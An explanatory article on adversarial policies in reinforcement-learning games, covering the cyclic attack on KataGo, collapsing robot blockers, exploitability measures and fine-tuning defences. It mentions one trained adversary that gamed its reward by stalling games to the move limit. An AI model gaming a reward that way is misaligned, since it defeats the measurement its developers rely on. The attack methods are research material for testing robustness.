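# Training game-playing agents to resist adversarial opponents

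## What is an adversarial policy?

An adversarial policy is a way of playing a game that beats one particular opponent without being very good at the game overall. The opponent, or victim, is usually a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, in which the program acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to make rewarded actions more likely. Such agents have surpassed human players at chess, Go and several video games, but some still lose repeatedly to adversaries that a beginner could beat. The adversary wins using only actions the rules allow, such as placing stones on a board or moving its simulated limbs.

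Researchers demonstrated these attacks on simulated robots in 2019 and on KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program, in 2022. Whether further training can protect a victim is partly a question of game theory, because how weak a player is depends on its opponent.

### The game and its equilibrium

The usual model is the two-player zero-sum Markov game. It has a set of states, such as board positions or the postures of two robots. In state s, the first player takes action a and the second takes action b. The next state s′ follows with probability P(s′ | s, a, b), and the first player receives a reward r(s, a, b). The game is "zero-sum" because the second player receives the negative of that reward, and "Markov" because the next state depends only on the current state and the two actions. The model covers games where players move at the same time, as the robots do, and games where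 they take turns, as in Go. For turn-taking games, *Stratagem* (2026), a paper on learning to reason through games, gives the waiting player an empty action.

A policy is the rule by which a player chooses, and it assigns a probability to each action in each state. Write μ for the first player's policy, ν for the second's, and V(μ, ν) for the total reward the first player can expect when the two meet. Against any fixed ν, some policy μ scores highest, and that policy is the best response to ν. A Nash equilibrium is a pair (μ\*, ν\*) in which each policy is a best response to the other. As a formula, in the form that *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives it:

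V(μ, ν\*) ≤ V(μ\*, ν\*) ≤ V(μ\*, ν) for every μ and ν.

The left half means that the first player gains nothing by abandoning μ\*, and the right half means the same for the second player and ν\*. The middle term is the value of the game. A player who sticks to the equilibrium is guaranteed at least that much on average, even against an opponent who has studied the policy for years.

Rock-paper-scissors is a simple example. Its value is zero, and the equilibrium is to throw each shape a third of the time. Suppose a player throws rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter each. An opponent who always throws paper then wins half the rounds and loses a quarter, for an average gain of 0.25 a round. Always throwing paper is a bad policy in general, since anyone who notices will switch to scissors, but no policy does better against this player. An adversarial policy likewise exploits the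 weaknesses of a particular player, but in a game far too large to write out.

Most strong game programs come from self-play, which *Tournament Informed Adversarial Quality Diversity* (2026) defines as training an agent against itself or its own earlier versions. The agent always faces an opponent of about the right strength, so training gets harder as the agent improves. Idealised forms of self-play provably converge to a Nash equilibrium, which gave some reason to hope that heavily trained agents would be hard to exploit. These proofs do not apply to large neural networks, whose training may never converge, or may converge to a pair of policies that are each robust only to small changes in the other.

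### Freezing the victim

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) tested that hope in *Adversarial Policies*. Their attack depends on a simplifying assumption, shared by almost all later work, that the victim does not learn while the adversary trains.

Let ν be the victim's policy. At each moment the adversary sees the state s and picks an action a. The victim's network draws its own action b with probability ν(b | s), and the game moves on. The adversary has no say in b. But because ν never changes, the same state always produces the same odds, and the victim's move becomes one more piece of chance in the surroundings, like the bounce of a ball. One can average over it:

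P_ν(s′ | s, a) = Σ_b ν(b | s) · P(s′ | s, a, b)

r_ν(s, a) = Σ_b ν(b | s) · r(s, a, b)

The victim is now part of the environment, so the two-player game becomes a Markov decision process. This is the ordinary setting of single-agent reinforcement learning, in which one learner maximises its reward in an environment with fixed rules.

This makes the attacker's job much easier than training the victim was. When two agents learn together, each faces an opponent that keeps changing, whereas the adversary's opponent is fixed, so any standard learning algorithm will do. The adversary is looking for a best response to ν. The attacker cannot calculate that policy directly because it does not know ν, and therefore does not know P_ν even if it knows the rules of the game perfectly. It has to play many games and learn from the results. It may still fail to find the best response, so an unsuccessful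 attack is only weak evidence that the victim is safe.

Gleave and colleagues argue that a victim that never adapts is the normal case for a deployed system. Developers of safety-critical software validate a model and then freeze it so that retraining does not introduce new faults.

### What the attacker can see and touch

Earlier attacks on trained agents tampered with what the agent observes. In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) gave Atari-playing agents adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to cause a mistake. This kind of attack assumes a powerful attacker who can change the agent's inputs directly. Another driver on the road can't edit the pixels in a car's camera image, and can only affect what the camera sees by driving differently. An adversarial policy is restricted in the same way, and can affect the victim's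 observations only through its own legal actions.

Attackers differ in how much they know about the victim. With black-box access, the attacker sees only the actions the victim takes. With gray-box access, the attacker can run the victim's network on any input, including positions that have never come up in play, and see the output. With white-box access, the attacker can also see the network's weights and internal activations. The 2019 robot attacks were black-box, and the KataGo attacks were gray-box.

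More access to the victim mostly lets an adversary train faster. In *Red Teaming with Mind Reading*, Casper, Killian and colleagues (2022) attacked twenty agents that had learned a simulated football game. Adversaries that could see the victim's internal activations did as well after 5 million training steps as black-box adversaries did after 50 million. Casper and colleagues consider the method more useful for finding faults before release than for exploiting them afterwards, because a system's developers nearly always have this access and outsiders often lack it. An attacker without access can make up some of the difference by training a second network to copy the victim from its observed play and using the copy to anticipate the victim's moves, as Bui, Mai and Nguyen (2022) did in *Imitating Opponent to Win*.

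### Robots that win lying down

The victims in the 2019 study came from an earlier project on competition between simulated robots. They had trained by self-play, against randomly chosen old versions of their opponents, for between 680 and 1,360 million time steps. Gleave and colleagues trained each adversary for 20 million steps, less than 3% as many, and gave it a reward only at the end of the game, positive for a win and negative for a loss or a draw. Training one adversary took about eight hours on four processor cores.

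In the game *You Shall Not Pass*, a humanoid runner tries to reach a finish line and a humanoid blocker tries to stop it. A normal blocker, trained by self-play, wins 47% of the time, while the adversarial blocker wins 86%. The adversarial blocker drops to the ground in a contorted heap and never stands up. The runner only has to go around it, but falls over without the two touching. Something similar happens in a penalty shootout, where the adversarial goalkeeper also stays on the ground.

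One might suspect that any sufficiently strange opponent would have this effect. The researchers checked by sending out opponents that moved at random or lay limp. Against the runner these won less than 1% of games, so strangeness alone does not explain the result; the adversary had found particular postures that upset this particular network. A runner that could not see the adversary's position did far better against it, which points the same way. (In the shootout, the random and limp opponents won 30% to 50% of games, so there the comparison says less.)

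The attack was weaker at sumo, where a robot loses as soon as it falls over, so the adversary cannot throw itself around. It learned to kneel in a stable position in the middle of the ring. One of the three humanoid victims fell over 88% of the time while trying to tackle it. Against the other two, the adversary won only 62% and 45% of games, less than the best normal opponent did.

Gleave and colleagues suspected that an adversary's success depends on how much of the victim's observation it controls. The victim sees the positions of its opponent's joints, which come to 24 numbers for a humanoid and 15 for a four-legged "ant". As they predicted, adversaries won far less often in ant sumo than in humanoid sumo. Others have reported a similar pattern in image classifiers, which are easier to attack when their inputs have more dimensions. However, the experiment compared only two robot bodies,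 and a four-legged robot is also harder to knock over than a two-legged one, so the result does not show that the number of dimensions caused the difference.

The victim and its self-play partner were not at a Nash equilibrium. If they had been, no new opponent could have done better against the victim than the partner did, but the adversary did much better. Fine-tuning the runner against the adversary stopped that adversary, though a new one then beat the fine-tuned runner.

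### How KataGo chooses a move

The robots were not especially skilled, which could explain their failures. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) chose KataGo because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit.

KataGo combines a neural network with a tree search. The network has two main outputs. The policy head gives a probability for each possible next move, and the value head estimates the chance of winning from the current position. To choose a move, the program builds a tree of possible continuations from the position on the board. It walks down the tree, at each step preferring moves that have scored well so far, or that the policy head rates highly and the search has seldom tried. When it reaches a position not yet in the tree, it adds the position, evaluates it with the network, and updates the average evaluations further up the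 tree. Each addition is called a visit. After using its allotted visits, KataGo favours the move whose branch has grown largest.

KataGo plays better with more visits. Wang and colleagues estimate that without search, when its moves come straight from the policy head, KataGo plays at about the level of a top-100 European player. They estimate that it becomes superhuman at around 128 visits per move, and at 4,096 it is far stronger than any human. KataGo learns by self-play, which trains its policy head to match the results of the search and its value head to predict who wins. Training the version under attack took at least 15,881 GPU-days, where a GPU-day is one day of computation on a single V100 graphics processor.

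### Training an adversary for Go

The attackers kept most of this method but replaced self-play with what they call victim-play. The adversary played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own turns, because the aim was to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. The adversary's network was much smaller than KataGo's and started from random weights.

An adversary that starts by playing randomly loses every game to KataGo, so it has little to learn from. The adversary therefore trained against a series of opponents, starting with early versions from KataGo's published training history. It moved on to the next opponent whenever it won more than half its games, or three quarters in the later stages. After the strongest network, it played the same network with more and more search visits per move. Someone attacking a closed program might not have weaker versions to train against.

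The search also had to change, because an ordinary tree search assumes that the opponent chooses moves much as the searching program would. That is true in self-play, but KataGo plays differently from the adversary. So wherever the tree reaches a position with KataGo to move, the adversary's search queries KataGo's own network and samples a move from its output, which requires gray-box access. This model of the victim is still imperfect, because it leaves out KataGo's search. Another variant runs that search too at every such position, which multiplies the computation by the victim's number of visits. The simpler version was good enough in most of the experiments.

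The first weakness that Wang and colleagues found in KataGo was that it passed too early. A game of Go ends when both players pass in succession, and under the computer rules that KataGo trained on, an empty area counts for a player only if it borders no enemy stones. The adversary fenced off one corner, scattered a few hopeless stones through KataGo's much larger territory, and passed. KataGo, playing without search, then passed too and lost on the count. The adversary won 99.9% of games this way after only 20.4 GPU-days of training. Some Go players objected that this was not a real defeat, because two humans would have agreed that the scattered stones were dead and given KataGo the game. Wang and colleagues replied that KataGo had lost under the rules it was trained and configured to use. They also wrote a patch that forbids early passing, which made the adversary lose every game, and then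 trained a new adversary against the patched program.

### The cyclic attack

This second adversary found a weakness that no simple patch would fix. Understanding it takes only a few rules of Go. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on the crossings of a 19 × 19 grid. Stones of the same colour that are adjacent along the lines form a group, which survives as long as it touches at least one empty crossing. When the opponent fills the last of these, the whole group comes off the board. The player who controls more of the board at the end wins.

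The adversary first places a small clump of stones, often a square of four, in a region where the victim is strong. By normal standards the clump is dead. The victim surrounds it with stones that join into a ring. Over many moves, the adversary builds a loose line of stones around the outside of the ring. It then closes the gaps in that line, fills the last empty points next to the ring and captures the whole ring, which usually decides the game.

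In one game that Wang and colleagues analyse move by move, KataGo's estimate of its own winning chances passed 90% before move 10. The adversary started on its square of four at move 20 and on the encirclement at move 74. Until move 189, more than a hundred moves later, KataGo could have saved the ring with straightforward play that someone with a few months' experience might find. Similarly, across many games, KataGo's value head estimates its probability of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and the figure often collapses only one move before the capture. Rings like this are rare in ordinary play.

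The win rates below are for the adversary at 600 visits per move. "Patched" marks the version of KataGo that cannot pass early.

| KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| No search (patched) | 100% | 1,048 |
| 4,096 (patched) | 95.7% | 1,052 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 82% | 50 |
| 10,000,000 | 72% | 50 |

More search helps KataGo, but the benefit grows slowly. At ten million visits, a single move takes over an hour on high-end consumer hardware, and the adversary still wins 72% of games. That figure comes from only fifty games, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from the high fifties to the low eighties. Training the adversary took 2,223 GPU-days, or 14% of the compute used to train KataGo. Much of that compute was used to generate games against victims that used many visits per move. A version from about halfway through, trained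 with 7.6% as much compute as KataGo, already won 94% of games against the patched program at 4,096 visits.

The cyclic adversary beats KataGo, which beats professionals, but it is not a good Go player. Tony Wang, a novice, beat it twice, by 36.5 and 65.5 points, and beat the passing adversary by more than 250, according to the project's *Human games* page. The team also let the public play the cyclic adversary on an online Go server for a month. After more than 2,300 games, it ranked around 17 kyu, a beginner's grade. The comparison is not perfectly fair, because the adversary's search treated its human opponents as if they were KataGo. Still, these losses justify calling the result an attack. If the adversary had beaten people as well, Wang and colleagues would have found a way to train a strong Go program with less compute, and its wins over KataGo would have been little evidence of any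 special weakness.

### Other programs and human players

Other Go programs share the weakness. Without further training, and with its search still predicting KataGo's moves, the adversary won 8 of 132 games (6.1%) against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 (3.5%) against ELF OpenGo. Both are superhuman programs that the best human players almost never beat. Meanwhile, a team at DeepMind trained adversaries against a copy of AlphaZero, whose training method KataGo follows. These adversaries won 90% of games when the copy played without search and 65% when it used 800 visits.

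People were better than the adversary at using the attack against other Go programs. Kellin Pelrine, a member of the research team who was one level below the top amateur ranking according to the Financial Times, studied the adversary's games and learned to set the trap himself. He then beat both KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits per move with no computer assistance. On the online server he won 14 of 15 games against its strongest bot, a custom build of KataGo run by someone else. In the other game he captured the ring, but the bot was far enough ahead elsewhere to win anyway. He also beat the bot after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would make a human professional expect to beat anyone.

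Other players have since used the trick against more programs, and the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, also lists Sai, Golaxy and FineArt as vulnerable to it. KataGo's developer responded by adding ring positions to the program's training, but Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2025), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, could still train new adversaries that beat the updated program. Keeping a program's network secret also gives little protection. Pelrine never queried the server bot's network and learned how to beat it from records of games against a different one.

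## How is exploitability measured?

An adversary's win rate against KataGo measures the threat from that adversary alone. To judge whether a defence has worked, researchers need a measure that covers every possible opponent, including those nobody has trained yet. In game theory, this measure is called exploitability, which is how much less a policy scores against its best response than equilibrium play would guarantee.

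### Exploitability and NashConv

Write v for the value of the game, V(μ\*, ν\*). The first player's policy μ guarantees only what it scores against the worst opponent it could meet, so its exploitability is

expl(μ) = v − min_ν′ V(μ, ν′)

The second player wants V to be low, so for that player's policy ν the formula is

expl(ν) = max_μ′ V(μ′, ν) − v

Neither number can be negative, since no policy guarantees its player more than the value of the game. Zero means the policy is as safe as equilibrium play.

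In rock-paper-scissors the value is zero, and exploitability is easy to work out by hand. The table gives the opponent's average gain per round.

| Player's policy | Opponent always plays rock | Opponent always plays paper | Opponent always plays scissors | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each shape a third of the time | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rock half the time, the others a quarter each | 0 | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0.25 |
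| Always rock | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 |

An opponent who mixes shapes only gets an average of these gains, so the largest number in each row is the exploitability.

The same arithmetic works for Go if a win counts as 1, a loss counts as −1, and the players alternate colours so that the game's value is zero. The cyclic adversary won 97.3% of its games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, so KataGo's exploitability at that setting is at least 0.973 − 0.027, or about 0.95, out of a maximum of 1.

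A related measure, NashConv, applies to a pair of policies. It adds up what each player could gain by switching to a best response while the other stays put:

NashConv(μ, ν) = [max_μ′ V(μ′, ν) − V(μ, ν)] + [V(μ, ν) − min_ν′ V(μ, ν′)]

The two V(μ, ν) terms cancel, so NashConv equals expl(μ) + expl(ν). It is zero exactly when the pair is a Nash equilibrium. Suppose the player who favours rock meets one who plays each shape a third of the time. The first player can't gain by switching, because every policy breaks even against uniform play, but the second could gain 0.25 a round by always playing paper. NashConv is then 0.25, all of it from the second player's possible gain, even though that player's current policy can't be exploited.

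Some papers, such as *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Bard and colleagues, 2022), divide NashConv by the number of players and call the result exploitability. The pair above scores 0.125 under that convention. Because this halves the figure in two-player games, comparing results across papers requires checking which definition each one uses.

### What a learned best response can prove

Measuring exploitability exactly requires computing an exact best response, which is feasible only in fairly small games. *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2025) provides programs that compute exploitability exactly for five games with hidden information, including liar's dice and a kind of tic-tac-toe in which players cannot see each other's moves. In these games, a player can face between 6 million and 27 million distinguishable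 situations, and the calculation takes roughly 30 to 90 seconds. Researchers have also computed exact exploitability for a two-player form of poker with fixed bet sizes, which has about 10^14 decision points. Go has about 10^170, far too many for any computer to go through.

In large games, researchers instead freeze the policy and train an opponent against it, which is exactly what the attackers of the robots and KataGo did. Call the trained opponent μ̂. It is one of the policies over which the maximum in the definition runs, so

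V(μ̂, ν) − v ≤ expl(ν)

The opponent's winnings are thus a lower bound on exploitability. If the opponent wins a lot, the victim is weak, barring chance error from the limited number of games. If it wins little, either the victim is strong or the opponent has not found the right policy. Against the player who favours rock, an opponent who had only tried scissors would lose 0.25 a round and might conclude that the player was excellent.

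A low exploitability measurement can be ambiguous. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025), a study of an agent called Solly that plays the bluffing game Liar's Poker, reports that trained opponents won about 1 unit a round against an early version of Solly but only about 0.25 against later ones. Solly may have become less exploitable, or its remaining flaws may have become too subtle for the opponents, whose networks had just three layers of 64 units. The paper therefore treats its figure as a lower bound on exploitability.

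### Local best response in poker

Poker researchers measured exploitability this way before anyone attacked KataGo. *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (Lisý and Bowling, 2016) studied two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, in which each player holds two private cards and can bet any number of chips. Its method, local best response, needs no training but requires access to the victim's policy, to look up how the victim would act with any given cards.

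The method keeps a probability for each of the 1,326 hands that the victim might hold. At the start of a deal, every hand that contains none of the attacker's cards is equally likely. When the victim acts, the method multiplies each hand's probability by the chance that the victim would have taken that action with that hand, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. This is Bayes' rule, and it gives the exact probabilities. The method then estimates the winnings from folding, calling and each of several raises, and picks the action with the highest estimate. These estimates assume that the victim may fold in reply but that there will be no more betting after that.

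The assumption about later betting is crude, so the method falls short of a true best response. But it plays legal poker, so its winnings are still a lower bound on exploitability. Lisý and Bowling tested it on four programs from an annual computer poker competition, including the second- and third-placed entries of 2016. Margins in the matches among that year's top three were under 0.024 big blinds a hand (the big blind is a compulsory bet that starts each hand). Local best response won more than 3 big blinds a hand from every program it was tested on. Folding every hand loses only 0.75 big blinds a hand, so each program would do worse than that against a worst-case opponent.

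The estimate depended heavily on how the researchers set up the attack. Local best response won 0.76 big blinds a hand from the poker program Slumbot when the attack could bet from the start, and 3.76 when it could bet only in the last two rounds. Its early bets had made Slumbot fold while the pot was still small.

Local best response at first lost to one further program, which distinguished every possible hand but had learned to handle only a few bet sizes. When local best response used only those sizes, it lost 0.54 big blinds a hand. The program was exploitable even then, because a full best response with the same sizes would have won 0.09 big blinds a hand. When Lisý and Bowling gave local best response 56 bet sizes to choose from, it won 2.4 big blinds a hand against the same program.

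### Learning a best response in any game

Local best response relies on rules of thumb about poker. Timbers and colleagues replaced them with a neural network that learns how good each situation is for the attacker. Their method, ISMCTS-BR, combines this network with a tree search like the one Wang and colleagues used against KataGo, which samples the victim's moves from the victim's own policy. In games with hidden cards, the method also draws the victim's cards at random before each simulated continuation, using the exact odds that local best response also uses.

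Timbers and colleagues first tested ISMCTS-BR on seven small games in which they could calculate NashConv exactly. Against policies close to a Nash equilibrium, it recovered between 95% and 99.9% of the exact value. It did less well in full-size poker, where it won 1.26 big blinds a hand from a reconstruction of Slumbot. With its best settings, local best response, a much simpler method, had won 4.02 from the original. ISMCTS-BR thus found less than a third of a known weakness, even though each experiment used more than 128 of Google's specialised AI chips. Accuracy in small games is therefore only modest evidence of accuracy in large ones.

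*How Much Due Diligence Before You Bid?* (2026), a study of simulated company takeovers, checks its learned best response against exact values in a smaller auction, then reports only a lower bound on exploitability for the larger one. A proof of safety would require a guaranteed upper bound for the larger auction, and finding one remains an open problem.

### Why ratings miss the problem

Go and chess players usually compare their strength by Elo rating. The gap between two players' ratings predicts the score when they play each other, so a player rated 207 points below an opponent should score about 23%. Like a plain win rate, an Elo rating averages over the opponents a player has faced, whereas exploitability depends on the possible opponent that would do best against the player. The rating therefore changes little after a rare but crushing defeat, and it doesn't reflect opponents outside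 the pool.

*Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) notes that fixed opponents can favour brittle agents that profit from those opponents' quirks, and gives this as a reason to measure exploitability. For example, if most of the opponents in a rock-paper-scissors pool play scissors, an agent that always plays rock scores highest, although it is as exploitable as a policy can be.

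A single number such as an Elo rating cannot represent non-transitivity, where A beats B and B beats C, yet C beats A. In a tournament between three players, one who always throws rock, one paper and one scissors, all three would get the same rating. Elo would then predict even matches, although the winner of each match is certain.

In a less artificial example from the robot contests, Gleave and colleagues compared the ordinary runner with the one that could not see its opponent. A normal blocker beat the ordinary runner 47% of the time and the blinded runner 78% of the time, so a rating based on normal opponents would rank the blinded runner well below the ordinary one. Against the adversary, the ordinary runner lost 86% of games, while the blinded runner won 99%.

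Timbers and colleagues also found signs in Go that choosing a program by head-to-head results can favor the more exploitable one. They trained two versions of AlphaZero that differed in how the network learned to evaluate positions. The weaker version won only 23% of the games between them, but ISMCTS-BR beat it in about 20% of games and beat the stronger version in about 40%.

But those percentages are lower bounds, so comparing them is risky. In the DeepMind work mentioned earlier, Timbers and colleagues trained the attacker in stages, against versions of AlphaZero that searched more and more, and its win rate rose to around 90%. (The 65% given earlier for 800 visits suggests that the attacker reached 90% against versions with less search.) The original percentages had badly understated how exploitable the programs were, and the gap between the two programs may partly reflect where the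 attacker's training stalled.

### Three measures of robustness

Exploitability alone doesn't measure how hard a policy is to exploit. This matters because an attack that takes years to find is less of a threat than one that takes an afternoon. Timbers and colleagues trained an attacker in a tiny form of poker against a player who always folds, and against an approximate equilibrium with almost exactly the same exploitability. The attacker took longer to learn to beat the approximate equilibrium.

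For Go, Tseng and colleagues proposed three measures that capture more of what a user might care about.

**Human robustness** means not making mistakes that a person would avoid. The definition supposes that an all-knowing observer watches the program play and can hand some of its decisions to a human of ordinary skill. The program is human-robust if there is no point at which the human, without hindsight, would consistently and intentionally get a substantially better result. The observer picks the moment because the human could hardly be expected to know in advance where the program will fail. "Consistently" rules out lucky guesses, and "intentionally" rules out accidents, such as a beginner wasting moves to capture stones that are already dead and so spoiling an attack they never noticed. KataGo fails this test because a player with a few months' experience could have saved its ring of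 stones.

**Training-compute robustness** is the amount of computation needed to find an attack. For a victim policy that uses a fixed amount of computation per move, robustness at level p is the least computation needed to train an adversary that wins at least a fraction 1 − p of games while using no more computation per move than the victim. So p is roughly the largest share of games the victim can still win. The cyclic adversary took 2,223 GPU-days to train and won 97.3% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, so KataGo's robustness at the 2.7% level in that setting is at most 2,223 GPU-days.

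The 50%-level is given as "at most" some amount because no one can try every training method, and an untried one may need less computation. Experiments therefore give only upper bounds on this kind of robustness, just as they give only lower bounds on exploitability. Any policy ties with itself on average, so an attacker can win half the games by repeating the victim's own training. The 50%-level therefore never exceeds the computation used to train the victim, and it is zero if the attacker can copy the victim's weights. The measure counts only computation, so it leaves out the effort of someone like Pelrine, who won by hand.

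**Inference-compute robustness** is how quickly the victim's win rate against an adversary improves as the victim gets more computation per move. Tseng and colleagues regard it as the most speculative of the three. They compare this improvement with the victim's improvement against a copy of itself that has a fixed amount of search. If the victim needs much more extra search to beat the adversary than to beat the copy, it is not correcting its mistakes efficiently. KataGo did poorly on this measure. Giving it about 2,400 times as much search only reduced the cyclic adversary's win rate from 97% to 72%.

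### When an attack stops improving

A plateau in an attacker's win rate is weak evidence that more training would not find a stronger attack. According to Tseng and colleagues, the cyclic adversary made little progress for a few hundred GPU-days, then abruptly found a strategy that worked even when KataGo searched deeply. By 164 GPU-days it could beat KataGo at one visit per move, but it had not yet discovered the cyclic attack. A team that had only two hundred GPU-days of compute might well have reported that KataGo was safe with search.

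Tseng and colleagues could not predict from their training curves how much more computation an attack would need, or whether it would ever succeed, because a curve that is flat before a breakthrough looks the same as one that will stay flat.

The starting point matters too. When the researchers started an adversary from a copy of KataGo instead of random weights, its win rate against KataGo stayed flat for 50 million training steps, even though the copy already played superb Go. Other runs had made clear progress by then. Another adversary's win rate was stuck at about 3% against a victim using 64 visits. Training went better once the researchers cut the victim to 4 visits and built up from there, so that plateau came from the order of the training opponents.

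### Testing a defence

A hardened victim is one that has had further training meant to make it resist adversaries. Testing it against the adversary that used to beat it can be badly misleading. Suppose the rock-paper-scissors player who favours rock learns from losing to paper, and now plays scissors half the time and rock and paper a quarter of the time each. The old adversary, which always plays paper, goes from winning an average of 0.25 a round to losing 0.25. But the player's exploitability is still 0.25, because an opponent can now win that much by always playing rock.

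A fair test therefore needs a new adversary trained against the hardened victim after the defence is finished. The victim should use the same search and settings in the test as it will in deployment. Tseng and colleagues sometimes saw large gaps between an adversary's win rate in training and in evaluation, partly because the victim's settings differed between the two. The adversary's wins must also be genuine. One of their adversaries learned to drag games out to the move limit, where the training program picked a winner from the unfinished board. The researchers began to count such games as losses for the adversary, and later penalised them more heavily, until it stopped stalling.

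Training one new adversary is not enough, because the result depends so much on luck. Gleave and colleagues trained five against each victim, with different random seeds, and used the best one. Using the best is right when the aim is a lower bound, since a single successful attack proves a weakness. *Mean-Field Diffuser* (2026), a study of games with very many agents, similarly takes the highest score from three different learning methods. Attackers should also vary the starting point of training. Tseng and colleagues tested one hardened victim with two extra adversaries, one trained from the finished cyclic adversary and the other from a version that had not yet learned the cyclic attack.

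Picking the best of many attacks introduces a bias, because some will have scored well by chance. Choosing the adversary on one set of games and reporting its score on another avoids this bias. Rudolph and colleagues took a similar precaution when comparing training methods, rerunning the most promising settings with ten new seeds before reporting results.

Finally, testers have to state how much computation the attack used, because an agent that resists a short attack may lose to a longer one. This happened in *Reinforcement Learning*, a thesis that trained agents for two-player video games. Its attackers first trained for 10,000 games against each agent, and the best agent for the basketball game *Double Dunk* seemed unexploitable. With 50,000 games, the attackers found ways to beat the *Double Dunk* agents, while the agents for four other video games mostly resisted the attacks.

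Attacking an agent thoroughly can take longer than training it. In *Regularized policy gradient with learned mixtures of Gaussians for games* (2026), training an agent for a multi-step game took under 4 hours, and estimating its exploitability took up to 12. If testers use a much smaller attack budget for the hardened victim than for the original, a lower win rate for the attacker may only reflect that difference.

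## Does fine-tuning against a known adversary protect the victim?

The simplest way to harden a victim is to train it against the adversary that beat it. The developer freezes the adversary and has the victim keep learning over many games against it. Researchers call this fine-tuning because the victim starts from its existing network instead of random weights. Fine-tuning usually protects the victim from that adversary. But when Gleave and colleagues attacked their fine-tuned victims again, the new adversaries won at least as often as the old one had.

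Fine-tuning reverses the roles in the original attack by holding the adversary fixed while the victim learns a response to it. This training reduces how much that adversary can win, but the victim may remain just as exploitable overall, like the rock-paper-scissors player who learned to beat paper. Exploitability might also fall if the adversary had found the victim's only serious weakness, or if fixing that weakness also fixed others, but only experiments can show whether it does.

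### The runner learns to beat the heap

Gleave and colleagues tried the defence in *You Shall Not Pass*, where the victim is the runner and the adversary is the blocker that collapses in a heap. They fine-tuned two copies of the runner. One played only the adversary, while the other played either the adversary or the normal blocker, chosen at random before each game. The training was otherwise the same as for the adversaries.

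Both copies learned to beat the adversary, a blocker that never stands up, and its win rate fell from 87% to around 10%. (The paper's main results give 86% against the original runner.)

The copy trained only against the adversary lost its ability to play well against the normal blocker. A network uses the same weights in every situation, so changes that help against one opponent can make it play worse against another. Training included no games against the normal blocker, so nothing in it would have revealed the damage.

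Mixing in normal games prevented most of this loss. The normal blocker had beaten the original runner 48% of the time, and it beat the runner trained on the mix 57% of the time, even though that runner had trained against it. Gleave and colleagues suggest that the original runner relied on cues that are useful against normal opponents but easy for an adversary to manipulate. That would fit the earlier result with the blinded runner, which also did worse against the normal blocker and far better against the adversary. The runner trained on the mix may also just have needed more training, and the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

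### A fresh attack on the fine-tuned runner

Gleave and colleagues then froze each fine-tuned runner and used the same attack method to train new adversaries against it. The new adversaries won at least as often as the first adversary had won against the original runner. By this measure, fine-tuning had not made the runner less exploitable.

But the new adversaries lay flat on the ground and tripped the runner, whereas the first adversary had never touched it. Gleave and colleagues take this as a hopeful sign, since the fine-tuned runners seemed to resist attacks that relied on confusing them and the adversary had to make physical contact instead. Tripping a runner is also closer to what a blocker is supposed to do.

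The new adversaries can also trip and beat the original runner, so fine-tuning probably did not create this weakness. The first attack had already found one way to win, and there was no reason to look for another until fine-tuning stopped that method from working.

This experiment covered one game, one original victim and one round of defence, so it shows that fine-tuning can fail against a fresh attack, but not how often.

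### Retraining against stronger adversaries

Three later studies developed stronger attacks and used them to retrain victims.

*Adversarial Policy Training against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2021) rewards the adversary for disrupting the victim as well as for winning. The method learns one model of how the victim chooses its actions and another of what the victim will see next, and uses both to estimate how a different move by the adversary would change the victim's next action. The adversary gets a bonus for causing a large change in the victim's action through a small change in what the victim sees. The bonus's weight varies from moment to moment, depending on how much the victim seems to be responding to the adversary. In *You Shall Not Pass*, these adversaries won about 60% of games on average, compared with about 50% for adversaries that Wu and colleagues trained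 with the 2019 method.

*Adversarial Policy Learning in Two-player Competitive Games* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2021) drops the assumption that one player's gain is always the other's loss. This assumption often fails during training. In the paper's version of robot sumo, for instance, both players lose 1,000 points for a draw. An adversary that only maximises its own reward may therefore do little harm to the victim, so Guo and colleagues trained theirs to maximise its own expected reward minus the victim's. This made the most difference in the strategy game *StarCraft II*, where players also earn points for collecting resources and killing enemies. The new adversary won 98% of games on a small map, compared with 31% for the 2019 method. When players were rewarded only for winning or losing, the two methods did equally well.

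The attack in *Imitating Opponent to Win* predicts the victim's moves with a learned copy of the victim, and also maximises the difference between the two players' rewards. In a stronger version, the copy also learns to oppose the adversary, so the adversary plans against a tougher opponent.

The table compares how the four studies tested their retrained victims.

| Study | Opponents in retraining | Opponents in the tests | Adversary trained against the retrained victim? |
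|---|---|---|---|
| Gleave and colleagues | Adversary alone, or a mix with the normal opponent | Same adversary, normal opponent, fresh adversaries | Yes |
| Wu and colleagues | Adversary alone | Same adversary, ordinary self-play agent | Not part of the experiment's design |
| Guo and colleagues | Half adversary, half normal | Same adversary, adversary from the 2019 method, ordinary agents | None reported |
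| *Imitating Opponent to Win* | Mix of adversary and normal opponent | Adversaries trained earlier, normal opponent | None in the main results |

All three later studies found that retraining the victim against an adversary helped it against that adversary. This does not contradict the 2019 result. Gleave and colleagues also found that retraining helped at this stage, with the adversary's win rate falling to 10%, and the later studies did not test beyond it.

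### The cost in ordinary skill

Wu and colleagues found the same forgetting as in the 2019 experiment. After retraining on games against the adversary, their victim could beat the adversary but could no longer beat ordinary agents.

Guo and colleagues had better results with an even mix of adversarial and normal games. Their retrained runner won 59% of games against an ordinary opponent, down from 60%. The humanoid sumo wrestler improved from 75% to 81%, and the *StarCraft II* agent from 46% to 83%. An improvement that large suggests the original *StarCraft II* agent was undertrained, and some of its new robustness may have come from additional training alone.

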